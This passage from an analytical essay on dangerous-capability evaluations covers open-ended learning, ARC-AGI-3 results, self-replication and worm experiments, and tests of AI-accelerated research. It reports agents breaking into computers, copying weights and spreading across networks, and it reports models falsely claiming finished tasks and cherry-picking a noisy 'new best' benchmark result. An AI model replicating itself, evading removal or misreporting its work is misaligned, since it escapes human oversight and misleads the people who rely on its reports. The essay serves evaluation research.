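For example, an observer who has studied ten aircraft designs might predict the twentieth design with an error of 3 and the thirtieth with an error of 5. The rising error is a sign of novelty. If studying five more designs reduces the error on the twentieth to 2, that is a sign of learnability. A television showing static doesn't meet the definition because the observer soon learns the pattern of the noise and has nothing new to learn. If someone keeps switching the television to unrelated random patterns, it stays novel but isn't learnable,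 because the old channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

Hughes and colleagues also allow for systems that are open-ended only up to a time horizon. Their example is AdA, an agent trained in a simulated world with 25 billion possible task variants. Its new abilities started to level off after about a month of training, so they give it a horizon of about one month.

A short test can easily miss such a plateau. Suppose one agent learns 50 new tasks in its first week and then 90% as many each week as in the week before, while another learns 50 every week. After five weeks, the first agent has learned about 205 tasks, not far behind the second's 250. After 20 weeks, the totals are about 439 and 1,000, and the first agent's total will never exceed 500.

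The definition has two drawbacks as a safety threshold. First, it includes narrow systems. AlphaGo could only play Go, yet it counts as open-ended because it kept finding strategies that human experts could learn from but not predict. Second, the definition depends on the observer. If a system's discoveries became too complex for people to understand, people could no longer learn from them and would stop classifying the system as open-ended just as it escaped their oversight.

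By the same definition, a model trained on a fixed dataset is not open-ended, because an observer who had learned everything in the data would find nothing new in the model's output. But Hughes and colleagues accept that this argument fails once a model can use its context to combine ideas and check them against the world, which agents with tools do.

Researchers in artificial life, who study evolution in software, had trouble measuring open-endedness long before language models. In the 1990s the philosopher Mark Bedau and his colleagues developed a test based on evolutionary activity statistics. They gave each component of an evolving population, such as a gene, a counter that rises for as long as the component survives. They also ran a "shadow" population in which survival was random, and treated a new component as adaptive only if its counter rose higher than chance would explain. They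 classed evolution as unbounded if adaptive components kept appearing and total activity kept growing. The fossil record passed this test, but early artificial worlds did not. In 2001 Alastair Channon reported that Geb, his artificial world of simple organisms with neural networks, had passed too. Geb was far simpler than life on Earth, so passing the test proved less than researchers had hoped.

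### The features of UAL as a checklist

The five features of unlimited associative learning (UAL) suggest a more concrete test. In a hypothetical example, not taken from a published test, a language-model agent runs a simulated factory where invented symbols and lights indicate which machines will work and which will break.

| Feature | Task in the factory | Within a session | In a new session, with stored notes |
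|---|---|---|---|
| Compound stimuli | Red squares and blue circles are safe, but red circles and blue squares are not | Likely | Likely, if the agent recorded the combinations |
| Novel stimuli | The symbols have no meaning outside the factory | Likely | Likely, if the notes describe them well enough |
| Second-order conditioning | A symbol predicts a good result, and later a light predicts the symbol | Likely | Likely, if the notes include both links |
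| Trace conditioning | A light goes off 200 steps before a machine breaks | Likely, if the model can still access that step | Possible, if the agent recorded the light before it knew that the light mattered |
| Quick revaluation | The safe and unsafe symbols swap | Likely | Uncertain, because old notes may mislead the agent |

Without stored notes or changed weights, the agent would fail all five tasks at the start of a new session. It could learn the rules again, but no faster than the first time. UAL is learning within a lifetime, so whether this counts as failing the checklist depends on what one regards as the agent's lifetime. The agent could pass without lasting memory if its lifetime is one session, but not if it is a year of deployment.

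Evaluators would need to rule out lucky guesses and prior knowledge. If each task had 20 two-way choices, an agent that guessed would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time. Evaluators could then delete the agent's notes and repeat the test. If the agent still did well from the first choice, it must have worked out the answers some other way.

A pass would show that the agent can form several kinds of new associations and, in the version with notes, carry them into later sessions. It would not show that the agent is conscious, because Birch and colleagues restrict that inference to living organisms. Nor would it show open-ended learning, because an animal with UAL could form an unlimited number of associations and still be limited in how far its abilities can grow. A honey bee, for example, can learn to recognise a vast number of patterns but cannot learn chemistry.

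Pezzulo and Levin similarly distinguish flexibility, which is finding new solutions in familiar contexts, from scalability, which is taking on entirely new problems and goals. In their cooking example, each new dish can become an ingredient in others. Flour and milk make dough, dough makes bread, and bread makes crumbs, so the number of possible recipes grows much faster than the number of original ingredients. An evaluator looking for dangerous learning should test whether an agent's skills build on each other in this way. The UAL checklist doesn't include this test.

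### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 comes closest to being a marker of learning in unfamiliar settings. The ARC Prize Foundation released this benchmark of 135 puzzle games in March 2026 and describes its design in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and presses one of a few keys or selects a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols, and the later levels combine ideas from the earlier ones.

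The designers worked to make the games different from each other. They checked whether one program could solve two games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate programs, which would mean the games were probably too similar. They also aimed for levels that random play would solve no more than once in 10,000 tries, but allowed easier introductory levels.

The score depends on how many actions a player takes, because an agent that understands a game should need less trial and error. If people need *h* actions to finish a level and the model needs *a*, the model's score for that level is (*h*/*a*)<sup>2</sup>, up to a cap. A model that takes twice as many actions as people gets 25%, and one that takes five times as many gets 4%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level provides 1/15 of the score and the last provides 5/15.

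Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people solved each game, not that a typical person could solve them all. The *h* in the formula comes from roughly the middle of the range for people who finished the level.

The best model at release, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. A model that finished only the first level of every five-level game, as efficiently as people do, would have scored 6.7%. The models were therefore failing at almost everything, not just playing inefficiently.

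Scores rose within months. The table combines the launch result with later scores from 凤凰网's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). In the standard setup, a model keeps between moves only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning and compresses long histories to fit in the model's context.

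| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had wrongly expected that people would remain more efficient than AI even after models learned to finish the games.

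### What changed when the scores rose

Some of the improvement came from letting models remember more. In July 2026 OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly. The official software deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. According to 凤凰网, fixing both problems raised the score in OpenAI's own comparison from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the text the model produced to a sixth. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that, with these changes, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first.

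This makes the earlier low scores harder to interpret. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that the foundation had studied 160 runs and attributed the failures of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to these errors. The errors may be real, but a model that keeps losing its train of thought could also appear to reason badly. GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics, so its 7.8% score was a poor guide to its general ability.

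Memory doesn't explain everything, however. On the same standard setup, OpenAI's models went from 7.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% with GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra probably learned how to play many more games, which ARC Prize calls a "step-function change". Squaring could also make a gradual improvement in efficiency look sudden. A model that finished every level would score 7.8% if it took about 3.6 times as many actions as people, and 62.7% if it took about 1.3 times as many. But ARC Prize observed a pattern closer to all or nothing, in which frontier models generally play about as efficiently as people once they have learned a game.

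Performance on ordinary computer work improved much less. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the score on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using software, rose from 65.7% to 72.6% between the same two models, although the time per task also fell by almost half. Benchmarks have different scales, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but the OSWorld result doesn't suggest a major transition between the two models.

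Mathematics provides some evidence that the ARC-AGI-3 score reflects broader ability. Faisal reports that the organisers linked the skills the test requires, such as planning and exploration, to recent proofs, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. But GPT-5.6 Sol's proof came before its maker's scores rose sharply, so a high score was not necessary for important mathematics.

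People also disagreed about what the result meant. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "Welcome to the AGI era" at the launch of GPT-6 Astra (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, has no agreed definition. ARC Prize defines it as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It did not claim that Astra had reached AGI, and pointed out that its games, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and goals.

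ARC Prize's caution is justified, because ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can learn a small, closed world within one attempt. It does not test whether playing the first 50 games makes the model better at the next one, or whether the model can invent anything. The foundation plans to test for invention in ARC-AGI-4, which it hopes to launch in early 2027.

A model may also score well because it has trained on similar puzzles. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 on an earlier version of the benchmark, the model used the correct number for each colour in its reasoning, although its instructions had not said which number stood for which colour. The foundation took this as strong evidence that the training data included many such puzzles. It deliberately made the private ARC-AGI-3 games different from the public ones. This makes memorisation less likely but doesn't rule out training on many similar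 games.

### Learning from earlier attempts

A test of lasting learning has to compare a system with its own past performance. Anthropic did something like this with the card game Slay the Spire. It reports that giving models files for keeping notes improved Claude Fable 5's performance three times more than Claude Opus 4.8's. This means that models are getting better at using memory, so a memory system that made little difference to one model may make a large difference to the next.

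Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, built an agent that learns a game entirely through its context and its own files. It uses the files to record the rules it has confirmed, the ideas it has ruled out and reusable scripts, and it can still read them after its context fills up and it has to start a new one. The agent scored 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3's public competition leaderboard with an open model running on a single graphics card. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices, so it isn't clear how much the files contributed.

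Some systems instead change their weights by training further during the test. Entrants in the 2024 ARC Prize competition used this method, called test-time training, to reach 53.5% on the private puzzles of the first ARC-AGI benchmark. Those puzzles were separate, so a system could do well without building up skills from one to the next.

Agents can also modify the software around them. In one advanced setup, GPT-6 Astra wrote its own tools for each ARC-AGI-3 game. For a maze with guards, it started with a navigation program, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened. This is a limited form of self-modification, because the tools change what the whole system can do while the model's weights stay the same. Skills built on each other within the game, but to demonstrate open-ended learning, an agent would have to keep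 doing this across many games and over a long period.

Tests of open-ended learning should cover dangerous skills as well. One of Anthropic's biological evaluations asks models to design RNA sequences. According to MCNAIR, which reviewed the evaluations of Claude Mythos 5.1, this task first appeared in May 2026 with Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic lists it among the automated tests for the higher of its two biological thresholds, which concerns whether a model could replace expert researchers or meaningfully speed up their work. Giving a model reports of earlier attempts at such a task would show whether it can build on previous work, as a laboratory does.

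The best of several attempts is usually better than the first, even without any learning. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten independent attempts will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. Evaluators should therefore compare the average score of attempts made with the reports to the average of attempts made without them. They should also try reports from an unrelated task, in case any long and detailed document makes the model work more carefully. If people or other models wrote the reports, an improvement would show that the model can learn from them, but not that it could have produced useful reports itself.

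### When the deployed system is no longer the tested one

Lasting learning undermines earlier evaluations because a test result applies to the system as it was when tested. An agent that has since collected six months of notes, tools and passwords may be able to do things the tested version could not. Suppose a rule-out test left a developer 99% sure that an agent was below a threshold. If there is a 10% chance that the agent has since learned enough to cross it, the developer should be only about 89% sure (0.99 × 0.90). Even a perfect original test would leave the developer only 90% sure.

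Memory alone can make a large difference to a model's score. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one ARC-AGI-3 setup and 99.9% in the other, mainly because the surrounding software preserved different information between moves. A developer who tested a model for a dangerous skill without lasting memory, then sold it with lasting memory, could underestimate the product's ability by a similar amount, even if the product never did any open-ended learning.

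Once agents learn separately, evaluators also no longer have a single product to test, because each customer's copy has its own history. If one agent in 1,000 had picked up a dangerous skill, a random sample of 100 agents would miss it about 90% of the time. Evaluators would do better to pick the agents that had run longest or worked on the most relevant problems.

The form of an agent's memory affects how hard open-ended learning is to manage. People can read an agent's notes, delete them or load them into a fresh copy for testing. Changes to weights are much harder to interpret, although a developer can still save copies and go back to an earlier one. Hughes and colleagues warn that open-ended systems are difficult to direct because they often lack a clear objective and are "increasingly unpredictable by design". A developer therefore could not predict what the system will learn next by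 reading its notes or saving its weights.

Developers could limit what an agent may store, or repeat their tests after a set amount of learning. Testing on fixed dates is less reliable because a system can change a great deal between them. In one of Frieder's ARC-AGI-3 entries, the software replaced the model's weights with a differently trained set after six hours. That change was planned in advance, but anyone who tested the agent for only five hours would not have seen the model that finished the run.

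## Testing for autonomous replication

Autonomous replication resembles the origin of life more than any other dangerous capability that developers test for, so it is a natural place to look for a transition marker. But people use the word "self-replication" for three achievements that differ greatly in difficulty:

- Copying files: the system duplicates its weights and scaffold. Any program with access to the files can do this.
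- Running a working copy: the system gets the files onto another computer with enough memory, installs the software they need and starts a copy that works without the original.
- Sustaining a population: the copies keep finding computers to rent or break into, and they replace the copies that people shut down, so that R, the average number of new copies each copy makes, stays at 1 or above.

A developer can delete one stray copy of a system, so most of the danger comes from a population of copies that sustains itself. Such a population could also make it harder to estimate the limits of the system's other abilities. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* that evaluators would have to consider what thousands or millions of copies could do with years of running time. For example, the copies might train better successors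 or carry out blackmail on a huge scale.

### Why unlimited heredity is the wrong marker

Unlimited heredity, Gánti's marker for life, is no evidence of what an AI model can do. Each copy of a model inherits billions of parameters that could take a practically unlimited number of values, but almost any computer file has this property. A file of only 100 bits has 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>30</sup>, possible versions, and a computer will copy any of them. In living things, unlimited heredity is evidence of a metabolism and a boundary because copying a long molecule reliably seems to take the machinery of a cell. A model's files can be copied with only a computer, which people have already built.

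A population of models also doesn't need to vary or evolve to be dangerous. Japanese knotweed spread across Britain essentially as a single clone, and it is still a serious pest. A thousand identical copies of a capable model could commit a thousand frauds. Variation would add to the danger, because identical copies share the same weaknesses, while a varied population would be more likely to survive once people had found a way to stop one of its members.

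Copies can inherit useful information without any change to their weights, which is closer to how people pass on ideas than to genetic inheritance. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, describes an experiment in which small models left notes for later copies. The first generation set up a model on a new device 45% of the time, while the best later generation reached 84%.

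### Testing the parts

Kinniment and colleagues' 2023 study, from METR, was the starting point for most later tests. They defined "autonomous replication and adaptation" as four abilities together:

- making money, for example through freelance work or crime;
- using money or other resources to get more computing power;
- installing itself on new systems and improving itself;
- noticing when a strategy has failed and trying another.

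The threshold for autonomous replication excludes the ability to escape from a developer's computers. If someone leaked or stole the weights, a model would no longer need to escape, and the threshold was meant to be useful in that case too.

They then built four agents from GPT-4 and Claude models and gave them 12 tasks, all meant to be easier than replicating in the real world. The easiest was to find a password in a set of files, and one of the hardest was to trick a student, who had agreed to take part, into revealing a login. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. While trying to trick the student, one agent researched a different person with the same name.

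Kinniment and colleagues concluded that these agents were far from being able to replicate. They did not extend this conclusion to every agent built from the same models, since further training or a better scaffold could make a large difference. They also did not think their tests could rule out replication by the next generation of models.

The tasks were also chosen to have different obstacles, so that scores would not all change abruptly when one ability improved. Someone looking for a transition marker instead tries to find one property that depends on everything else.

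AISI's *RepliBench*, released in April 2025, was a much larger set of tests of the same kind. AISI adapted fault tree analysis, an engineering method that works backwards from an event to what would have to happen first. This gave four domains: obtaining the model's weights, obtaining money and computing power, getting a copy running on new computers, and keeping it running outside human control. The benchmark divides these into 20 families of tasks. AISI's announcement lists 65 individual tasks in one place and 86 in another.

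The best of seven models had a pass@10 score above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on the hardest versions of 9 of them. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) identifies this model as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Pass@10 is a generous measure because it counts a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds on 6.7% of attempts will succeed at least once in ten tries about half the time.

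A model that rarely succeeds at each step of replication may still complete the process if it can retry after a failure. Suppose replication takes four steps and the model has a 6.7% chance of success on each try at a step. With up to ten tries per step, it would complete all four about 6% of the time. If a single failure ended the run, it would complete all four in about one of every 50,000 runs.

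The models did well at tasks with clear interfaces, such as renting computers and moving cryptocurrency. They did badly at setting up agents that would keep running, and all of them failed the identity check, a simplified version of those banks use. By summer 2025 two models had passed 60% on a subset of 11 of the 20 families, but AISI found that the models were still better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing themselves on new computers and staying there.

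### What failing a part rules out

According to AISI, a model that cannot do all of RepliBench's component tasks probably cannot replicate autonomously, but one that can do them all might still fail to replicate. Evaluators can therefore use RepliBench to rule out this capability, but not to confirm it.

When a model fails on one component, evaluators can infer that it cannot replicate only if that component is necessary, and AISI adds the qualification "under the model we are considering". An agent that rents computers needs money and may have to pass an identity check, but an agent that breaks into computers needs neither. A model that fails the identity check has therefore failed on only one route to replication, and evaluators have to check the others separately.

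A failure is also evidence of safety only if the model was unable to do the task. AISI saw some models claim to have finished tasks when they had done nothing, and others refuse to continue after noticing that their environment was simulated. It also expected scores on the identity check to rise substantially as image generators improved, since the check requires a convincing photograph and a matching identity card. A safety argument based mainly on failures at this check could have become invalid because of better image generation, which has little to do with replication.

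### Testing the whole

A month before the release of RepliBench, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* that 11 of 32 AI systems could already replicate. They counted a replication only if it produced a running copy that had the same functionality as the original and could keep running if the original stopped. They therefore mainly used models with downloadable weights, because a copied agent that relied on OpenAI's servers, for example, would stop working if OpenAI shut them down.

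Each system had ten trials and no instructions on how to proceed. The success rate rose from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70% for one with 123 billion. With only ten trials, a model that failed every time could still have a true success rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence.

These results seemed to contradict reports from OpenAI and Google DeepMind that stronger models could complete only a few of the component tasks. The likely explanation is that the Fudan team's test involved fewer steps. Their systems already had access to the target computer, so they only had to transfer the files, install the necessary software, and start the model and its scaffold. They did not have to earn money, open an account or break in.

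The Fudan claim is credible in this narrow form, and later teams have succeeded under harder conditions. But the result is weak evidence that a model could sustain a population of copies. *SOCK* (2025), which proposes another self-replication benchmark, similarly criticizes existing experiments for often leaving out persistence and for giving too little weight to practical constraints such as paying for computing power.

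Air and colleagues at Palisade Research made the task harder by requiring agents to break into the target computer first. A run counted as a success only if the new copy answered requests. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of 36 runs (81%) and GPT-5.4 in 12 of 36 (33%).

These figures exclude runs in which the model refused. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs and succeeded in only 15% of all runs. Excluding refusals is reasonable in a test of capability, but the resulting higher figure overstates the chance that GPT-5.4 would comply and succeed.

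Both models installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, instead of copying themselves, because their own weights are on their developers' servers. Under the Fudan team's definition, this is not self-replication, because the copy lacks the original's abilities. The next round of copying would depend on Qwen's skill instead of Claude's. When that Qwen model tried to copy itself, it succeeded in 19% of runs.

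The lower figures for the open models are therefore better evidence of self-replication than the 81%. A smaller and newer model, Qwen3.6-27B, copied itself in 33% of runs. In a separate demonstration, it spread from a computer in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India, with each copy breaking into the next machine. The spread took 2 hours and 41 minutes from a single prompt, and the researchers then stopped it.

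### Where the attempts failed

Air and colleagues also recorded how far each run got. The table shows the share of runs, excluding refusals, in which three generations of Claude reached four of the milestones.

| Milestone | Opus 4 (May 2025) | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took control of the target | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Copied the weights to it | 22% | 86% | 97% |
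| Started the copy | 11% | 70% | 94% |
| Got an answer from the copy | 6% | 16% | 81% |

A test that measured only breaking in would have rated the three models as equal, although one was far better at replication than the others. The end-to-end score jumped from 16% to 81% in three months, but it did not reflect earlier progress on the middle steps. Opus 4.5 was already much better than Opus 4 at those steps, but it usually failed at the final step.

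Some failures also occur between the parts of the task. The larger Qwen model split the job between two agents, one to break in and one to install the copy. It took control of the target in 30 runs, but the second agent started in only 15 of them. Separate tests of breaking in and installing would not include this handover, so a model could pass both and still fail to replicate itself.

Failing an end-to-end test is also weak evidence of inability. Air and colleagues attribute many of the failures after this handover to the agent running out of context or a file transfer taking too long. A better scaffold might fix either problem without changing the model.

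### Objections to the Palisade study

In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, experts were more worried about criminals using AI agents to automate known hacking methods than about AI escaping on its own. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, another critic, O'Reilly, pointed out that the researchers had placed the vulnerabilities deliberately and that malware has copied itself between computers for decades.

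Air and colleagues concede much of the objection about the vulnerabilities. Each target had one weakness that was easy to exploit and none of the defences that a company would normally have. Each also stored login details in a place where real websites rarely keep them, and the prompt gave the target's address. They think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would probably be finding vulnerable computers powerful enough to run the model, and they did not test this. The 81% success rate therefore applies to easy targets that someone has already found.

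O'Reilly's point about malware matters even more for the idea of a marker. In 2017 a worm called WannaCry encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days, using fixed instructions and no AI. Spreading through the world's computers is therefore not, by itself, a sign of intelligence. But people could stop a worm like WannaCry by fixing the flaws it used. A worm that could devise new attacks would be much harder to stop, so evaluators need to test whether a replicating system can adapt.

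### Spreading through a network

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) tested autonomous replication on an isolated network of 33 machines with common security weaknesses. The worm used an open model small enough to run on a single graphics processor and planned a separate attack for each machine. In 15 seven-day runs, it spread to an average of 20.4 machines and reached up to seven generations.

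The worm also exploited three vulnerabilities that became public after the model's training cutoff, using security advisories it read while running. A worm with fixed instructions could not have done this, so the experiment is good evidence of adaptation.

Many of the infected machines did not hold a full copy of the model. The weaker machines sent their questions to those with a suitable graphics processor, which ran the model. This arrangement would not meet the Fudan team's requirement that a copy be able to survive alone, but it hardly makes the worm less dangerous, because defenders would have to remove every machine that ran the model.

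Guan and colleagues also dispute the conclusion of earlier evaluations that small models are too weak for this kind of attack. They argue that small models can already make good enough decisions but lack detailed technical knowledge, which a scaffold can supply. Their scaffold gave the model relevant guidance at each stage and recorded what it had discovered. If they are right, poor elicitation led some earlier evaluators to rule out a real danger.

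The worm did not hide, but nobody in the experiment was trying to find it or repair the machines. Even without this opposition, about 13 of the 33 machines remained uninfected in an average run.

### Small models on household devices

Replication would be harder to stop if it did not need powerful computers. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) reported experiments at Anthropic with much cheaper hardware. A model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. They also split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each.

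The divided model produced 0.39 tokens (short pieces of text) per second. At that speed, an agent would need about 43 minutes to write 1,000 tokens and about three days to write the 100,000 that a long task might take. Zhou and Freeman therefore expect such a population to take days to double.

In another experiment, Zhou and Freeman tested whether a model could spread through eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices. GLM-5.2, a larger open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. If small models keep improving at their historical rate, Zhou and Freeman expect them to match GLM-5.2 at this task by the end of 2026.

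The devices in this experiment did not require a login, so Zhou and Freeman treat the result as an upper bound on real-world success. According to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server because the devices were too small for it. It was therefore installing other models, as Claude did in the Palisade study, and turning off its server would have stopped further spread.

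According to Nolan, Rocky Linux founder Gregory Kurtzer objected that the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and still did not show self-replication. He also noted that the researchers had started the programs themselves and told them to spread.

Zhou and Freeman partly agree with the first objection. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) quotes them as saying, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Their warning combines separate results: a small model can set up a model on unfamiliar hardware, cheap devices can run a medium-sized one, and a large one can spread through an unprotected network. These results do not demonstrate full replication, and RepliBench has the same limitation, because a model that succeeds at each part may still fail at the whole task. The warning is still a reasonable forecast, particularly because open models have improved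 so quickly.

The second objection concerns motive. A capability test does not need to show that a model would spread unprompted, because a person could tell it to, just as people release ordinary worms. Evidence on whether models would try it unprompted is mixed. AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts by the end of 2025, but Air and colleagues cite a study in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when under operational pressure and given access to a group of computers.

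### How close a demonstration comes to a marker

An end-to-end demonstration, like any direct test, satisfies the second premise of the marker argument almost automatically, so it is much better evidence of danger than a high score on the component tasks.

A successful replication test supports a conclusion only about conditions like those in the test. Qwen3.6-27B repeatedly copied itself onto powerful, undefended computers whose addresses it had. The worm built by Guan and colleagues found and attacked varied machines on a vulnerable network. Neither had to keep replicating while people removed its copies, the ability that would make a population so hard to get rid of.

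Evaluators could add this opposition in an isolated network by removing each copy after a set time and gradually shortening that time until the population died out. Guan and colleagues' averages give a crude estimate of when this might happen. Growing from one machine to about 21 in seven days is equivalent to each copy making a new one every 2.3 days, so defenders who removed copies within a shorter time, on average, would push R below 1.

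The true figure could be quite different, because growth slows as a small network fills up and real networks have fewer easy targets. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion, but a worm that doesn't try to hide would probably be easier to notice than most intruders.

Such a test would show how much opposition a system could survive, which is more useful to defenders than a pass-or-fail result. AISI lists end-to-end tests in realistic security environments as future work, and says they are hard to build because real systems are complex. Developers may also have less reason to fund them now that, as Air and colleagues note, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI treats autonomous replication alone as a trigger for stronger safeguards.

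## Testing whether AI is speeding up AI research

Unlike autonomous replication, the automation of AI research is still a threshold in its own right at Anthropic. The company wants to recognise the feedback loop between better AI and faster AI research in its early stages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it finished in early 2026 and shared only with selected partners, gives two conditions. Either one is enough to cross the threshold:

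- the model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost;
- AI dramatically accelerates AI progress, for example by doubling its pace.

The second condition counts only the acceleration that AI causes, not faster progress that comes from Anthropic hiring more people or buying more chips. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough to meet the condition, because discoveries become harder to make and experiments need computing power as well as ideas.

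Both conditions are hard to observe. Demonstrating the first directly would require Anthropic to run its research without its researchers, and measuring the second would require knowing how fast progress would have been without AI. Anthropic has therefore tried several indirect tests.

### Timed research tasks

The first tests were engineering problems with automatic scoring. For each one, Anthropic set score thresholds that corresponded to a number of hours of expert work. A model that scored below them probably lacked abilities it would need to speed up research, so Anthropic used the suite to rule out that capability.

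The table shows five of the results from April 2026. A kernel is a small program that runs on an AI chip.

| Task | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview | Highest mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a kernel | 190× | 399× | 300× (40 hours) |
| Forecasting a time series (error, lower is better) | 5.8 | 4.55 | Below 5.3 (40 hours) |
| Speeding up language-model training | 34× | 52× | 4× (4–8 hours) |
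| Training a four-legged robot | 21.0 | 30.9 | 12 (4 hours) |
| Building a compiler (complex tests passed) | 66% | 77% | 90% (40 hours) |

Mythos Preview passed all the 4-hour and 8-hour marks and two of the three 40-hour marks, missing only the compiler one. Anthropic concluded that the suite no longer gave evidence that its models were below the threshold. The missed mark does little to weaken that conclusion, since a model could speed up AI research without being good at building compilers.

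Passing the suite did not show that the model was above the threshold either, because all the tasks were verifiable and much of a researcher's work is open-ended. Anthropic was no longer running the suite by September 2026, when it assessed the model's successor, Claude Mythos 5.1.

### Evidence from everyday work

Anthropic then relied mainly on its own staff's experience with the models. In April it asked 18 people about Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer, and four thought it had a 50% chance of being able to do so after three months of work on its scaffold. Anthropic did not discuss the question with the respondents afterwards, but it suspected that doing so would have lowered these numbers, as it had with the previous model.

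Even if all 18 respondents had said the model could replace an entry-level researcher, it might not have met the first condition, because replacing everyone, including the senior staff who choose what to work on, is a much higher bar. The survey is more useful as a list of the model's weaknesses, which included managing ambiguous work for a week, understanding the organisation's priorities and checking results.

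Anthropic also published examples of the model's mistakes. In one, an employee asked Mythos Preview to make some code run faster. After improving the code, the model ran about 160 more experiments, mostly repeats of identical code, to get a lucky measurement. The typical time was about 7.58 microseconds, but the model recorded a single result of 7.473 as its "new best". A competent researcher would know that a 1.4% improvement from unchanged code is noise.

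Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision, a qualitative judgement based on conversations with employees and observations of their work. Anthropic calls the judgement informed but admits that it is hard to explain to outsiders, because the model does so well on anything clear enough to serve as a formal test. People who work with a model every day may well notice weaknesses that don't show up on benchmarks, but outsiders cannot check their judgement, and the company has a commercial interest in the answer.

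With CoBench, a newer internal test, Anthropic tries to turn some of this experience into a score. It gives a model a snapshot of the company's code, logs, documents and internal messages from a past date. The model has to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved, and another model grades its answer against the cause they found. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored below that.

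CoBench is more realistic than the timed tasks because its problems come from real work. It is still a rule-out test, since someone who can find faults in a system may not be able to design a better one. Mythos 5.1 also scored slightly below Claude Opus 5 on CoBench, although Anthropic's staff found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more useful for the same kind of work. Anthropic suggests that Mythos 5.1 may have scored lower because it ran shorter investigations.

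### Putting every model on one scale

Anthropic checks the second condition by looking for a change in the pace of progress. A single benchmark doesn't work for this, because old models score near zero on a hard one and new models score near 100% on an easy one. Anthropic therefore uses a capability index that combines many benchmarks. It adapted the index from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, whose method resembles item response theory, which educational testing uses to put students and exam questions on the same scale.

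The method gives each model *m* a capability *C<sub>m</sub>* and each benchmark *b* a difficulty *D<sub>b</sub>*. It predicts the model's score as:

score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−α<sub>b</sub>(C<sub>m</sub> − D<sub>b</sub>)</sup>)

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The number α<sub>b</sub> determines how quickly scores rise as models improve, and it is low for a benchmark that mixes easy and hard questions.

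For example, suppose two benchmarks have difficulties of 1 and 3, and α<sub>b</sub> is 2 for both. A model with capability 2 should score 88% on the easier benchmark and 12% on the harder one. If another model has taken only the harder benchmark and scored 50%, its capability is 3, and it should score 98% on the easier one. Two models can therefore be compared even if they have never taken the same test, as long as other models have taken overlapping sets of benchmarks that link the two tests.

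Nobody knows the capabilities or difficulties in advance, so a computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores. The original study had 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal.

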